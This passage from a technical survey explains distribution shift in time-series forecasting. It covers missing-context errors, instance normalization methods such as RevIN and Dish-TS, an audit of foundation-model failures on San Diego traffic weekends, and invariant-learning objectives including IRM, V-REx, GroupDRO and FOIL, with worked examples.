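A forecaster without a holiday flag and one with a flag but few past holidays may make equally large errors on holidays. Training on more days from the same mixture can distinguish the two cases. Without the flag, the bike forecast stays at 68 however many mornings the training data contain, whereas a forecaster with the flag averages over past holidays and improves as they accumulate. If evening counts on holidays have a standard deviation of 20 trips, the standard error of that average is 10 trips with four holidays and 2 trips with 100.

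The effect of giving holidays more weight in training also depends on whether the model has the flag. Without it, weighting the two day types equally moves the forecast from 68 to 80, which makes it more accurate on holidays and less accurate on workdays. With the flag, the model can fit holidays more closely without losing much accuracy on workdays, although the weights add no new information about holidays.

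A missing context also leaves a pattern in the errors. The errors of the 68-trip forecast cancel out over the whole training set but not within each context, as in Chen and colleagues' illness data.

Missing variables seem to be a common problem outside image recognition. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) contrasts images, which people label consistently, with tabular data, where missing variables and hidden confounders often change the relationship between inputs and outcome. Trip counts are more like tabular data, because the same count can be followed by quite different numbers of trips that evening.

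Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, make a similar division for classifiers, between attributes that correlate with the label only in training, attributes or labels that are rare in training, and attributes absent from it. They trained more than 10,000 models, using 20 methods on 12 image, text and medical datasets, and found that existing methods made results for the worst-served groups more robust under some of these shifts but not others. Forecasting could turn out differently. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut to Nowhere*, note that research on spurious correlations has focused mainly on classification. Still, the result is a good reason to diagnose a failure before choosing a method.

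### Telling the causes apart

Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, offer a way to start. Let R_train(x) and R_use(x) be a model's expected error for input x in training and in use, and let S be a distribution over inputs that are common in both. The rise in error is then exactly

(E_S[R_train] − E_train[R_train]) + E_S[R_use − R_train] + (E_use[R_use] − E_S[R_use])

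The first term is large if familiar but difficult inputs have become more common, the second if the same inputs now lead to larger errors, and the third if the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training. To estimate S, Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell training inputs from new ones, and give the most weight to inputs it cannot confidently assign to either group.

In the bike example, every input is 50, so the outer terms are zero and the middle term accounts for the whole rise of 576. A broken proxy or a changed mechanism could produce the same result. Cai and colleagues suggest searching for extra inputs that make the relationship similar in both periods. Here, adding the day type and retraining removes the rise, which suggests that the forecaster lacked context. If no available input removes it, the forecaster may need data from the new period. Once a holiday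 flag is added, poor forecasts for rare holidays show up mainly in the last term.

*Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (2025) uses a simpler check, which compares the average value of a series at each level of a contextual variable, such as temperature, across the training, validation and test periods. Large differences between periods suggest a spurious correlation, but they don't identify the cause, because each average also depends on the mix of other variables in that period. If holidays become more common, for example, the average at a given temperature can change even though temperature has the same effect as before.

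Choosing which inputs to use is even harder without outcomes. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) describes simulations in which two different disturbances gave the inputs the same distribution. Keeping a particular input was better under one disturbance, but dropping it was better under the other when that disturbance was large. A method that chose its inputs from summaries of their distribution could not distinguish the two cases, and its error was between that of always keeping the input and that of always dropping it.

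### Links between places

Traffic forecasters usually use data from many sensors at once, so a shared context has more chances to look like a direct link between sensors. Two nearby sensors can measure separate streams of traffic. If concerts regularly fill both roads, a model may learn to forecast one from the other, and a crash on one road can then spoil its forecast for the other. Xia, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Deciphering Spatio-Temporal Graph Forecasting*, therefore include each sensor's surroundings as a confounder, alongside conditions that change over time. *Causal Adjacency Learning for Spatiotemporal Prediction Over Graphs* (2024) raises a similar concern about models that learn from data which places to connect, since those connections may not suit new conditions.

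In *PRELUDE*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how much forecasters depend on shared movement. At test time, they changed only the weights that seven trained models use to combine readings from several sensors. Giving every target the same weights should have destroyed most of a model's advantage if that advantage came from knowing which sensors matter for which target. On the traffic dataset PEMS08, all seven models kept most of their advantage. Even CGTFra, which selects different sensors for each target, kept 94 percent of its advantage when it averaged all the other sensors.

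Song and colleagues argue that commuting peaks raise readings everywhere, while an incident affects only a few sensors after a delay, so the much larger shared movement hides the specific links. In synthetic data where they had planted such links, a search for delayed correlations found one third of them in the raw series and 96.7 percent after they removed the shared component. They call the models' reliance on the shared movement "spurious dependency", but that movement did improve forecasts on ordinary test data. The experiment shows what the models rely on, but does not measure how much accuracy they lose when the shared pattern changes.

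A forecaster can also exploit an event that affects both its training series and a series it has never seen. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz in which a model forecast metro ridership in Madrid after training only on other public transport series, such as bus and train ridership. Its mean absolute error was 439 when those series stopped before the test period and 248 when they continued through it. Some of the improvement could have come from the additional training data.

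Their own experiment makes that explanation less likely. They trained two versions of a small neural network on seven stock indices and some unrelated series, then used both to forecast the S&P 500 during 2020. Neither version was trained on the S&P 500. The version whose stock data ran through December 2020 had an MAE of about 190 up to 1 May, compared with 217 for the version whose stock data ended in December 2019. After that date the two were almost equal, at 108.3 and 108.7, so the advantage was confined to the crash and its immediate aftermath. Real forecasts would not have this kind of advantage, because the other indices' future values would not be available.

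Research on self-driving cars includes a more direct test. In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark every car, cyclist and pedestrian that might have influenced the vehicle's driving in recorded scenes. They then deleted all the others and had models forecast the vehicle's path. The correct path stayed the same, but the models' errors changed by an average of 25 to 38 percent of their original size. That figure includes errors that shrank, as they often did, so it measures sensitivity to irrelevant road users rather than lost accuracy. Some of the sensitivity may have arisen because the edited scenes looked unfamiliar, since people had marked only 13 percent of road users on average and the deletions left many roads nearly empty. Randomly deleting irrelevant road users during training made the models less sensitive.

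## Does a larger shift do more harm, and can rescaling the inputs undo it?

Many recent forecasters rescale each lookback window before they forecast. Rescaling removes changes in the level and spread of a series, such as yearly growth in electricity demand, and needs no information about context. A shift can therefore be very large in the raw data without making the forecast less accurate.

### Rescaling each window

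The most widely used version is reversible instance normalization, or RevIN, which Kim, Kim and colleagues proposed in 2022 in *Reversible Instance Normalization for Accurate Time-Series Forecasting against Distribution Shift*. It has four steps:

1. Calculate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the lookback x.
2. Subtract μ from every value and divide by σ, which gives z = (x − μ)/σ.
3. Give z to the forecasting model g.
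4. Multiply the model's output by σ and add μ, so that the forecast is ŷ = σ g(z) + μ.

If the last three trip counts at a bike station were 80, 100 and 120, then μ is 100, σ is 20 and the model receives −1, 0 and 1. An output of 1.5 becomes a forecast of 130 trips. At a busier station with counts of 280, 300 and 320, the model receives the same three numbers, so the same output becomes a forecast of 330.

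RevIN also stretches and shifts the rescaled values by two learned constants and reverses this on the output. Berthelier, Nabil and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reversible Instance Normalization*, found that these constants made almost no difference, but that the rescaling itself greatly reduced error on some data. They trained PatchTST, a neural forecaster, to predict a day of electricity use from the week before, and tested it on later dates and on customers absent from the training data. Its MSE was 61.16 with no rescaling, 23.55 when they rescaled everything by a single mean and standard deviation from the training data, and 0.93 with RevIN. It fell to 0.59 when they also calculated the training loss on rescaled values, probably because large consumers then no longer dominated the loss.

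On road traffic data, however, MSE was 12 to 19 percent higher with RevIN than with the single mean and standard deviation. Levels in that dataset differ little between periods and between sensors, so RevIN had little shift to remove. By Berthelier and colleagues' measurements, it moved the training and test distributions further apart.

Foundation models practically need some form of rescaling because they must forecast series with values of any magnitude. In *A Comparative Study on How Data Normalization Affects Zero-Shot Generalization*, Ahmed, Krompaß and colleagues (2025) trained small versions of four such models and tested each on datasets it had not been trained on. The average MASE was 9.38 on raw values and 1.02 with RevIN.

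### When the horizon has a different level

RevIN restores the forecast with the lookback's own mean and standard deviation. If demand is about to climb, as it does every morning, g has to supply the whole difference. Dish-TS, the method of Fan and colleagues, instead uses two small networks, one to describe the lookback and one to predict the level and scale of the horizon:

ŷ = ξ_h g( (x − φ_b) / ξ_b ) + φ_h

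φ is a level and ξ is a scale, and the subscripts b and h mark the lookback and the horizon. Both networks take only the lookback as input. In the version Fan and colleagues tested, each level is essentially a learned weighted sum of the lookback values, and each scale is the root mean square distance of those values from the level. The training loss also penalizes the squared difference between φ_h and the true mean of the horizon, which trains the second network to predict that mean.

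With Autoformer as the forecasting model, Dish-TS had a lower MSE than RevIN in all 12 comparisons, by 8 to 36 percent. Fan and colleagues had removed Autoformer's time inputs, so the gain might be smaller for a model that receives the hour and the day of the week. Dish-TS also predicts the level φ_h from past values, so if nothing in the lookback distinguishes the eve of a public holiday from any other evening, φ_h will be the same on both.

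### Why a large shift can leave the error unchanged

Write m(x) and s(x) for the mean and standard deviation of the lookback. A forecaster with instance normalization has the form

f(x) = s(x) g(z) + m(x), with z = (x − m(x)) / s(x)

Now multiply every value in x by a positive number a and add b. The mean becomes a m(x) + b and the standard deviation becomes a s(x). The rescaled lookback is then

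(ax + b − a m(x) − b) / (a s(x)) = (x − m(x)) / s(x) = z

The model g receives exactly what it received before, so its output g(z) is also the same. The last step now multiplies that output by a s(x) and adds a m(x) + b. Taking out the common factor a gives

f(ax + b) = a ( s(x) g(z) + m(x) ) + b = a f(x) + b

If the true future y also changes to ay + b, the absolute error becomes |ay + b − a f(x) − b| = a |y − f(x)|. Changing only the level (a = 1) leaves the absolute error unchanged. Doubling the series (a = 2, b = 0) doubles the absolute error, so the error stays the same percentage of the series.

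Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye use this result in *Severe but Harmless* to explain why common measures of shift may be poor indicators of harm. One such measure, the Wasserstein-1 distance, is the average distance that readings would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Adding 1,000 to every reading gives a distance of 1,000 and adding a million gives a distance of a million, but neither changes the forecaster's MAE. If weekend traffic were exactly half of weekday traffic at every moment, the distance would be half the average weekday flow, but the MAE would fall by half.

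The result depends on the lookback and the horizon shifting together. On the morning of a public holiday, the lookback still contains ordinary working days, and values drop only in the horizon. The forecast stays at the working-day level, so the whole drop appears as error. This is why foundation models that rescale every window can still do badly on holidays.

Dish-TS has only part of the property. Doubling every value in the lookback doubles both levels and both scales, and so doubles the forecast. But adding b to every value shifts a level by b only if the learned weights sum to one. Dish-TS can therefore use the raw level, but its behavior is less predictable at levels absent from its training data.

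Real software follows the proof closely. Chronos-2 standardizes the lookback and then applies an inverse hyperbolic sine to compress extreme values (*Chronos-2*, 2025). The second step acts on already rescaled values, so it counts as part of g. Bishi and colleagues multiplied a real traffic window by two and got exactly doubled forecasts from Chronos-2. Adding 1,000 changed its MAE by 0.78 percent, which they attribute to low-precision arithmetic. The largest deviation for TimesFM was below two parts in ten million. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) adds that fixed numerical stabilizers can break the exact equality. A typical stabilizer is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and it matters mainly when a window is nearly flat.

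### What rescaling cannot repair

Rescaling gives every lookback a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 but doesn't change its shape, so a working day with two rush hours and a Sunday with one long afternoon peak are still different inputs. *NoRIN* (2026) points out that this limit applies to every method that only multiplies and adds, however well it estimates the level and scale.

Piao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TIFO*, measured how much training and test data still differ after rescaling. They split each window into cycles of different lengths and compared the strength of the cycles in the two sets. RevIN reduced the difference by 78 percent on hourly data from an electricity transformer but only 44 percent on household and business electricity use. A smaller difference did not always bring better forecasts. On both electricity and weather data, FAN, which removes the strongest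 cycles from each window, left a larger difference than RevIN, but both forecasters tested had a lower MSE with FAN.

The level that RevIN removes may be useful. Berthelier and colleagues give the example of a series that cannot rise above some maximum. If a road can carry 2,000 vehicles an hour, counts of 600, 800 and 1,000 leave room for growth, while counts of 1,600, 1,800 and 2,000 leave none, but RevIN turns both into −1, 0 and 1. A model that forecasts 1,200 in the first case therefore has to forecast 2,200 in the second.

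Rescaling also can't help when the relationship between past and future has changed. If the bike scheme's customers start working from home, for example, the morning count looks ordinary both before and after rescaling. Kim and colleagues argued that the gap between a lookback's statistics and its horizon's should stay roughly constant, so a model could learn it once. Berthelier and colleagues found that this is rarely true of real datasets.

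### Nine shifts in road traffic

In their audit, Bishi and colleagues tested whether the shifts that look largest harm forecasts the most. They ran Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, without further training, on traffic speeds from 207 sensors in Los Angeles and 325 in the San Francisco Bay Area, and on traffic flow from 716 sensors in San Diego. Each model received the last 512 readings from a sensor and forecast the next 12, which cover one hour of speeds or three hours of flow.

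In each dataset, Bishi and colleagues compared weekends with weekdays, off-peak hours with peak hours, and one geographic cluster of sensors with the rest. A forecast counted toward a time regime only if all 12 steps fell inside it. The table gives the Wasserstein-1 distance and the change in MAE for each comparison. Distances are comparable only within a dataset because the datasets use different units.

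| Dataset | Shift | Wasserstein-1 distance | Chronos-2, change in MAE | TimesFM, change in MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles (mph) | Weekends | 4.3 | −1.5% | −4.5% |
| | Off-peak | 6.8 | −28.3% | −35.5% |
| | Other places | 5.5 | +18.7% | +20.6% |
| Bay Area (mph) | Weekends | 4.2 | −51.4% | −48.1% |
| | Off-peak | 7.4 | −52.9% | −54.7% |
| | Other places | 3.5 | −19.9% | −20.1% |
| San Diego (vehicles per 15 minutes) | Weekends | 55.1 | +28.6% | +8.4% |
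| | Off-peak | 142.2 | −33.7% | −35.2% |
| | Other places | 92.6 | −26.1% | −25.7% |

Seven of the nine shifts did not raise the MAE of either model. Off-peak hours had the largest distance in every dataset, but both models were more accurate during them. San Diego weekends had the smallest distance in their dataset, but were the only time regime in which the models did worse. Across the nine shifts, the rank correlation between distance (as a share of the largest in each dataset) and the average change in MAE was −0.47 (p = 0.20). Two other measures, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and the difference in means, also did not distinguish the harmful shifts from the others.

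The negative sign of that correlation means little. Peak traffic is harder to forecast, so error falls when the shift is from peak to off-peak hours and rises when it is the other way, although the distance is essentially the same. If off-peak hours had been the reference and peak hours the shift, the same published figures would give a correlation of about +0.73. Bishi and colleagues ran a fairer test, using lost skill relative to a historical average instead of error, and found a correlation of +0.02. Nine shifts are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but they do not support using distance as a warning of lost skill.

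The equivariance proof explains only part of this result, because distances calculated on rescaled windows did not track the harm any better. Another reason is probably that all three measures ignore time order. If a road's daily peak moves from eight in the morning to noon, the set of readings can stay the same, so that the measured distance is zero even though a forecaster that expects the old peak will be badly wrong.

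Chen, Mehra and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Time-Series Dataset Similarity using Wasserstein Distance*, reached a more favorable conclusion about using distance to compare datasets. They trained two forecasters on one dataset at a time and tested them on 30 datasets. When they trained on a traffic or an electricity dataset, the distance to the test dataset had a correlation above 0.60 with the forecasting loss, but when they trained on Uber trips, the correlation was negative for one of the forecasters. Bishi and colleagues suggest that level and scale vary more between datasets than within one. The distance measure used by Chen, Mehra and colleagues may matter as much, because it also compares how readings at different times vary together and so responds to some changes in shape.

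Whether a shift counts as harmless also depends on the error measure. During San Diego's off-peak hours, Chronos-2's absolute error fell by a third, but its relative error rose by 63 percent because there was less traffic. On Los Angeles weekends, both models' MAE fell slightly, but the historical average improved more and overtook TimesFM. For other places in Los Angeles, error rose, but the historical average lost even more accuracy, so those sensors seem to be harder to forecast by any method. For other places in San Diego, whether error rises or falls depends on the number of clusters used to divide the sensors. With a different division, only six of the nine shifts would be harmless.

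### The San Diego weekends

On San Diego weekends, the historical average had an MAE of 21.57 vehicles per 15 minutes, compared with 23.82 for TimesFM and 26.14 for Chronos-2. Weekends were not inherently harder to forecast, since the historical average had a larger error, 27.93, over the whole test period. Three neural networks trained on San Diego data that included weekends also did better on weekends than overall. A user who chose Chronos-2 for its weekday accuracy would have got worse weekend forecasts than from the historical average.

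Bishi and colleagues resampled whole days to measure the uncertainty. The 95 percent interval for Chronos-2's increase in error was 13 to 45 percent. For TimesFM it was −2 to 20 percent, so its smaller increase could be due to chance. The evidence for a weekend failure therefore comes mainly from one model in one city.

Almost all of the increase in error came on Saturdays. Chronos-2's error was 67 percent higher on Saturdays than on weekdays but only 2 percent higher on Sundays. TimesFM's was 34 percent higher on Saturdays and 10 percent lower on Sundays. The length of the lookback probably explains much of this. At 15-minute intervals, 512 readings cover 128 hours, so a forecast made at noon on Saturday uses data going back to 4 a.m. on Monday, with none from the previous weekend. By Sunday, the lookback contains a full Saturday.

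Bishi and colleagues then tried to repair the weekend forecasts. The table lists the main attempts, including several with Graph WaveNet, a neural network they trained on the San Diego data.

| Forecaster | Change | Weekend MAE |
|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | None | 26.14 |
| Chronos-2 | Test-time adaptation | 27.80 |
| Chronos-2 | Lookback of 48 hours | 26.80 |
| TimesFM | None | 23.82 |
| TimesFM | Lookback of 48 hours | 23.11 |
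| Graph WaveNet | Trained on all weekdays | 24.67 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on a smaller weekday sample | 29.27 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on a same-size sample with weekends | 15.35 |
| Graph WaveNet | Trained on weekends only | 15.60 |
| Router | Chooses a model by day type | 21.57 |

Test-time adaptation updates a model while it is in use. Bishi and colleagues prepared a small set of added weights on weekdays, then updated them with one training step on each lookback, without using any future values. On held-out weekdays, this adaptation lowered the training loss (an error measure for probabilistic forecasts) by 13.1 percent. The improvement did not carry over to weekends, where adaptation raised the loss by 8.3 percent and the MAE from 26.14 to 27.80.

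Shorter lookbacks removed older weekdays without adding any weekend data. Cutting the lookback to 48 hours changed the weekend MAE by about 3 percent, and cutting it to 24 hours made both models clearly worse. Bishi and colleagues did not try a lookback long enough to include the previous Saturday, which would have been a more direct test.

They also gave Graph WaveNet the same per-window rescaling that foundation models use. The gap between its weekday and weekend errors narrowed from 43 to 26 percent, but its weekend MAE was 27.85, higher than the 24.67 it reached after ordinary training on weekdays. Its weekday accuracy must therefore have worsened too, so the narrower gap does not show that rescaling helped.

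The training experiments give the clearest evidence about the cause. A network trained only on weekdays might fail on weekends because it has less data or because its training data contains no weekends. To separate these explanations, Bishi and colleagues kept the number of training examples fixed and changed only which days they came from. The weekday sample gave an MAE of 29.27, and the random sample that included weekends gave 15.35, about half as much. Training on all the weekdays lowered the error only to 24.67, so the extra weekday data did not make up for the missing weekends.

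A small share of weekend examples seems to be enough. The network did as well with a random sample, where only about two in seven examples would come from weekends, as with one made up entirely of weekends. This is encouraging for contexts that are rare rather than absent. However, weekends are far more frequent and more alike than snowstorms, so the result may not extend to snowstorms.

Whether Chronos-2 failed for the same reason is less certain. Its pretraining data almost certainly contain weekends from other series, and may include the San Diego dataset, which appears in a public pretraining collection. On Saturdays, the model may have lacked a recent example from the same road, or an input that marked the day as a Saturday. The experiments also cover only road traffic and two foundation models, and rescaling might matter more or less for electricity or disease counts.

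The repair that worked for the frozen models was a router, which left both models unchanged. Bishi and colleagues built it to choose a forecaster according to whether the forecast falls on a weekday or a weekend, which is known in advance. For each type of day, it used whichever of Chronos-2, TimesFM and the historical average had the lowest error on separate validation data. This was Chronos-2 on weekdays and the historical average on weekends, so the router's weekend MAE of 21.57 is the historical average's. Over the whole test period, the router's MAE was 20.46, compared with 21.70 for Chronos-2 alone and 18.50 for a Graph WaveNet trained on all types of day.

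## What does invariant learning do, and can it work on time series?

Even with rescaled inputs, a forecaster can rely on relationships that hold in some contexts and fail in others. Invariant learning is meant to stop the model from using those relationships. It needs training data divided into several environments, such as seasons or cities, each with a single distribution. If an input's relationship to the target changes between environments, the method treats that input as unreliable.

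### What has to be true

Liu and colleagues set out two assumptions behind most of these methods. Some part of the input, X_I, must determine the target apart from random noise ε, and the target must depend on X_I in the same way in every environment:

Y = g(X_I) + ε (sufficiency)

P(Y|X_I) is the same in every environment (invariance)

X_I can be invariant even if its distribution differs between environments. Winter is colder than summer, but temperature can still be an invariant feature for electricity demand if a day at 15 °C leads to the same demand in both seasons.

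The bike-hire forecaster without a holiday flag breaks both assumptions. If working days and holidays are the two environments, 50 morning trips are followed by 60 evening trips in one and 100 in the other. The inputs don't include the day type, so the method has no stable relationship to find.

### Three training objectives

Let R_e(f) be the average error, or risk, of a model f in environment e. When the environments are the same size, ERM minimizes the sum of the risks, so a large gain in one environment can make up for a loss in another.

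Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, proposed a stricter rule, known as IRM. They split the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into a forecast. IRM then solves

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

subject to: w has the lowest risk of any predictor using Φ, in every environment e

If the best weight on a feature is high in one environment and low in another, no single w can be best in both, so Φ must leave that feature out. With squared error, requiring one w to be best everywhere means that the same values of the features Φ keeps must have the same average outcome in every environment where they occur.

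Enforcing this condition is hard, because checking it means finding the best predictor separately in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore also proposed a practical version, IRMv1. It multiplies the forecast by a number w, fixes w at 1, and penalizes the model if a different w would do better in any environment:

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + λ (dR_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ]

The derivative is zero when scaling all the forecasts slightly up or down would not reduce the error. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

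Krueger and colleagues introduced variance risk extrapolation, or V-REx, in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020). It penalizes differences in the size of the errors:

Σ_e R_e(f) + β Var_e(R_e(f))

They proved that as β goes to infinity, so does the objective for any model whose risk differs between training environments.

GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the risk in whichever environment is worst:

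minimize max_e R_e(f)

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) found that training to reduce error in the worst group fails on large neural networks without extra precautions. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly has little training error left to reduce in any group. With stronger regularization or early stopping, accuracy in the worst group rose by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks.

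GroupDRO and V-REx are related, but *Towards out of distribution generalization for problems in mechanics* (2022) describes GroupDRO as interpolating between the training risks and the REx family, which includes V-REx, as extrapolating beyond them. In effect, using V-REx means assuming that if errors differ a little between the training environments, they may differ much more in a new one.

### A calculation with advance bookings

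Suppose that Y is a day's demand for hire bikes, measured as a difference from the average. X1 is the demand that the temperature and the day of the week would suggest, and X2 is the number of bikes booked in advance. A small model based on an example by Arjovsky and colleagues is

Y = X1 + noise with variance 1

X2 = Y + noise with variance v

The variance v is 0.1 in the first environment and 0.5 in the second. It rises when more people cancel or turn up without booking. Earlier bookings and later demand both depend on people's plans, but the demand does not cause the bookings.

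The best forecast in either environment has the form (1 − b) X1 + b X2. Its error is (1 − b) times the noise in demand minus b times the noise in bookings, so

MSE = (1 − b)² + b²v

The MSE is lowest when b = 1/(1 + v), so the best weight on bookings is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.67 in the second. Because these weights differ, IRM drops bookings. V-REx with a very large β also drops them, because the two risks differ by 0.4b², which is zero only if b is zero. GroupDRO keeps bookings with a weight of 0.67, the best weight for the second environment, because that environment has the larger error at any nonzero weight.

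| Forecaster | Weight on bookings | MSE if v = 0.1 | MSE if v = 0.5 | MSE if v = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the first environment | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 8.27 |
| ERM on both | 0.77 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 5.97 |
| GroupDRO | 0.67 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 4.56 |
| X1 alone (IRM, or V-REx with very large β) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If a change in the cancellation policy raises v to 10, using X1 alone is by far the best of the four. But while v stays at 0.1, discarding bookings makes the MSE eleven times as large. The first environment's forecaster beats X1 alone until v passes 1.2, more than twice the highest value in training. If v switched between 0.1 and 10, discarding bookings would lower the average error only if v were 10 on more than one day in nine.

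Arjovsky and colleagues judge a model by its worst error over all possible environments, including some with arbitrarily large changes to X2. By that standard, any weight on bookings is unacceptable. Most operators expect milder changes, and for them the accuracy lost on ordinary days by ignoring bookings matters too.

GroupDRO's result in the table reflects a general limit. Arjovsky and colleagues proved that, under technical conditions, GroupDRO's solution is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the risks in the training environments. GroupDRO can give a difficult environment more weight, but it cannot reject an input that is useful in every training environment.

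V-REx has a different weakness, which matters for holidays and storms. It requires equal errors across environments, but some conditions are harder to forecast even with the right inputs. Suppose the noise in demand has variance 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, while v is 0.5 in the first and 0.1 in the second. X1 alone then has MSEs of 1 and 2, so V-REx penalizes it. A weight of 0.61 on bookings gives an MSE of about 0.34 in both environments, so that solution has a lower V-REx loss however large β is. IRM would still exclude bookings, because their best weight differs between the environments (0.67 and 0.95).

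### How IRM can fail

The bookings example has two environments and only one unreliable input, and this ratio matters. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) studied a classification problem in which some features have a fixed relationship with the label and others vary by environment. They proved that, even with unlimited data, linear IRM is sure to find the right solution only if there are more environments than varying features. With fewer environments, some solution that uses the varying features satisfies IRM's condition and has a lower training risk than the right one.

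The same thing can happen with bookings. Suppose there is a second unreliable input, such as hotel reservations, which equals Y plus independent noise of variance 0.5 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. The average of the two unreliable inputs has a noise variance of 0.15 in both environments. Its best weight is 0.87 in each, so it satisfies IRM's condition, and its MSE of 0.13 is far below that of X1 alone. If both variances later rise to 10, the MSE becomes 3.80. A third training environment in which both variances were 0.1 would have exposed the problem. Forecasters often have many more unreliable inputs, because every past value in the lookback may contain one.

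For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that more environments may not help unless they come close to covering everything that can happen. They constructed a model that matches the right solution on nearly all the training data but acts like an ERM model elsewhere. Its IRM penalty is tiny, yet in a sufficiently different environment it does no better than ERM, and if the unreliable correlations reverse, it is wrong almost every time. They extended all their results to V-REx and similar objectives. They proved that such a model exists, but not that training will always find it. Still, environments such as seasons and lockdowns overlap little, so a model could behave differently in each.

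*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) describes a simpler failure in IRMv1. In its example, a model predicts a label from two binary inputs. The first input agrees with the label 90 percent of the time in every environment. The second agrees 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 75 percent in the other, but only 10 percent in the test environment. The full version of IRM uses only the first input and has a test loss of 0.18, while ERM uses both and has a test loss of 0.28. The linear version of IRM that IRMv1 approximates has a test loss of 0.38, which is worse than ERM, even though ERM has no invariance condition.

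The linear version fails here because its condition is too weak. Full IRM compares the average outcome across environments for every value of the features. The linear version has only one equation per environment, and some models that rely on the second input also satisfy these equations. Adding training environments does not help if the second input agrees with the label more than 72 percent of the time in all of them. When Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images with the same structure, IRMv1 and ERM had about the same test loss. On the original image problem, where the unreliable input is the stronger of the two, IRMv1 was clearly better than ERM.

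IRM is also sensitive to small samples. Kamath and colleagues took three environments in which the linear version had found the right solution and changed the rates of agreement by at most half a percentage point, as random sampling might. The linear version then predicted zero for every input, because no useful model satisfied all three conditions exactly. IRMv1 with a moderate λ tolerates some sampling error, but *Meta-Learned Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) reports that it also approximates IRM poorly when each environment has too little data. An environment of two or three past Christmases would have far larger sampling errors than those Kamath and colleagues introduced.

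Later work has fixed some of these faults. Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, argue that V-REx lacked theoretical support and replace the variance in its penalty with the standard deviation. In the bookings example with β = 1,000, this change reduces the weight on bookings from about 0.26 to 0.01, because the variance shrinks with the fourth power of that weight and the standard deviation shrinks only with the square. Part of the gap arises because β means different things in the two formulas.

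*The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) proposes a different condition, called MRI. In one regression experiment, ERM's error rose from 0.16 in training to 1.37 in testing, and IRMv1's rose from 0.23 to 0.62 under the better of two optimization methods. MRI's errors were 0.45 in training and 0.46 in testing, practically the same as those of a model that knew which features to use. These replies improve the test for invariance, but they still need environments in which the unreliable relationships differ.

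### FOIL, a version for forecasting

Liu and colleagues designed FOIL specifically for time series. They start from the problem that some factor Z outside the inputs, such as a new policy or an epidemic, almost always affects the target. Like the missing holiday flag, Z breaks sufficiency, and it also breaks invariance if it is more common in some environments than others.

FOIL assumes that Z affects the whole horizon in a simple way:

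Y = α(Z) Y_suf + β(Z)

Here Y_suf is the part of the future that the inputs determine. Z can stretch it by a factor α and shift it by an amount β, but cannot change its shape. FOIL therefore compares only shapes. It normalizes the true future and the forecast, each by its own mean and standard deviation, and calculates the MSE between them. If the true values are 60, 80 and 100 and the forecast is 160, 180 and 200, this normalized loss is zero. In general it equals 2(1 − r), where r is the correlation between the forecast and the true values over the horizon.

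RevIN uses the mean and standard deviation of the lookback window, while FOIL's loss uses those of the true future, which is possible only in training.

This loss ignores the level of demand, which an operator has to know, so FOIL adds the ordinary ERM loss with a weight λ₁. This brings back some of the influence of Z. The assumption about Z also fits some events better than others. A heatwave might raise demand by a similar proportion all day, but a public holiday also moves the peaks, and an accident may affect only part of the horizon.

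FOIL then has to find its own environments, because few time series come with labels for them. It gives each training window a random label and repeats four steps:

1. Update the shared forecaster, using the current environments.
2. Freeze its internal representation and train a separate output layer for each environment.
3. Move each window to the environment whose output layer forecasts it best.
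4. Replace each label with the most common label among its neighbors in time.

Step 1 minimizes

mean_e R_e + λ₁ R_ERM + λ₂ Var_e(R_e)

where each R_e uses the normalized loss. The last term is the V-REx penalty. Steps 2 and 3 look for groups of windows that need different forecasts despite similar representations, and step 1 then tries to remove the features that made the groups differ. Only the shared forecaster makes predictions in use.

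Step 4 uses a vote because context usually changes slowly. On flu data, two inferred environments corresponded mainly to winter and summer. But the vote can remove short contexts. With hourly data and 24 neighbors on either side, 49 windows vote on each label, and at most 24 of them can begin on a one-day holiday, so an isolated holiday would always be outvoted. The number of neighbors therefore has to be small enough to preserve the shortest context of interest.

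### What FOIL adds to rescaling

Liu and colleagues compared FOIL with other methods on Informer, a neural forecaster. The table gives the MSE for forecasts 96 steps ahead on daily exchange rates and on two sets of hourly temperatures from electricity transformers. NST is another method that normalizes the inputs, and EIIL infers environments by looking for the groups that most violate the IRM condition.

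| Method used with Informer | Exchange rates | Transformer 1 | Transformer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.782 | 0.965 | 3.070 |
| V-REx | 0.781 | 0.874 | 3.238 |
| GroupDRO | 0.781 | 0.880 | 3.192 |
| IRM | 0.716 | 0.495 | 2.910 |
| EIIL | 0.540 | 0.673 | 1.252 |
| RevIN | 0.169 | 0.108 | 0.236 |
| NST | 0.151 | 0.118 | 0.258 |
| IRM with RevIN | 0.160 | 0.105 | 0.234 |
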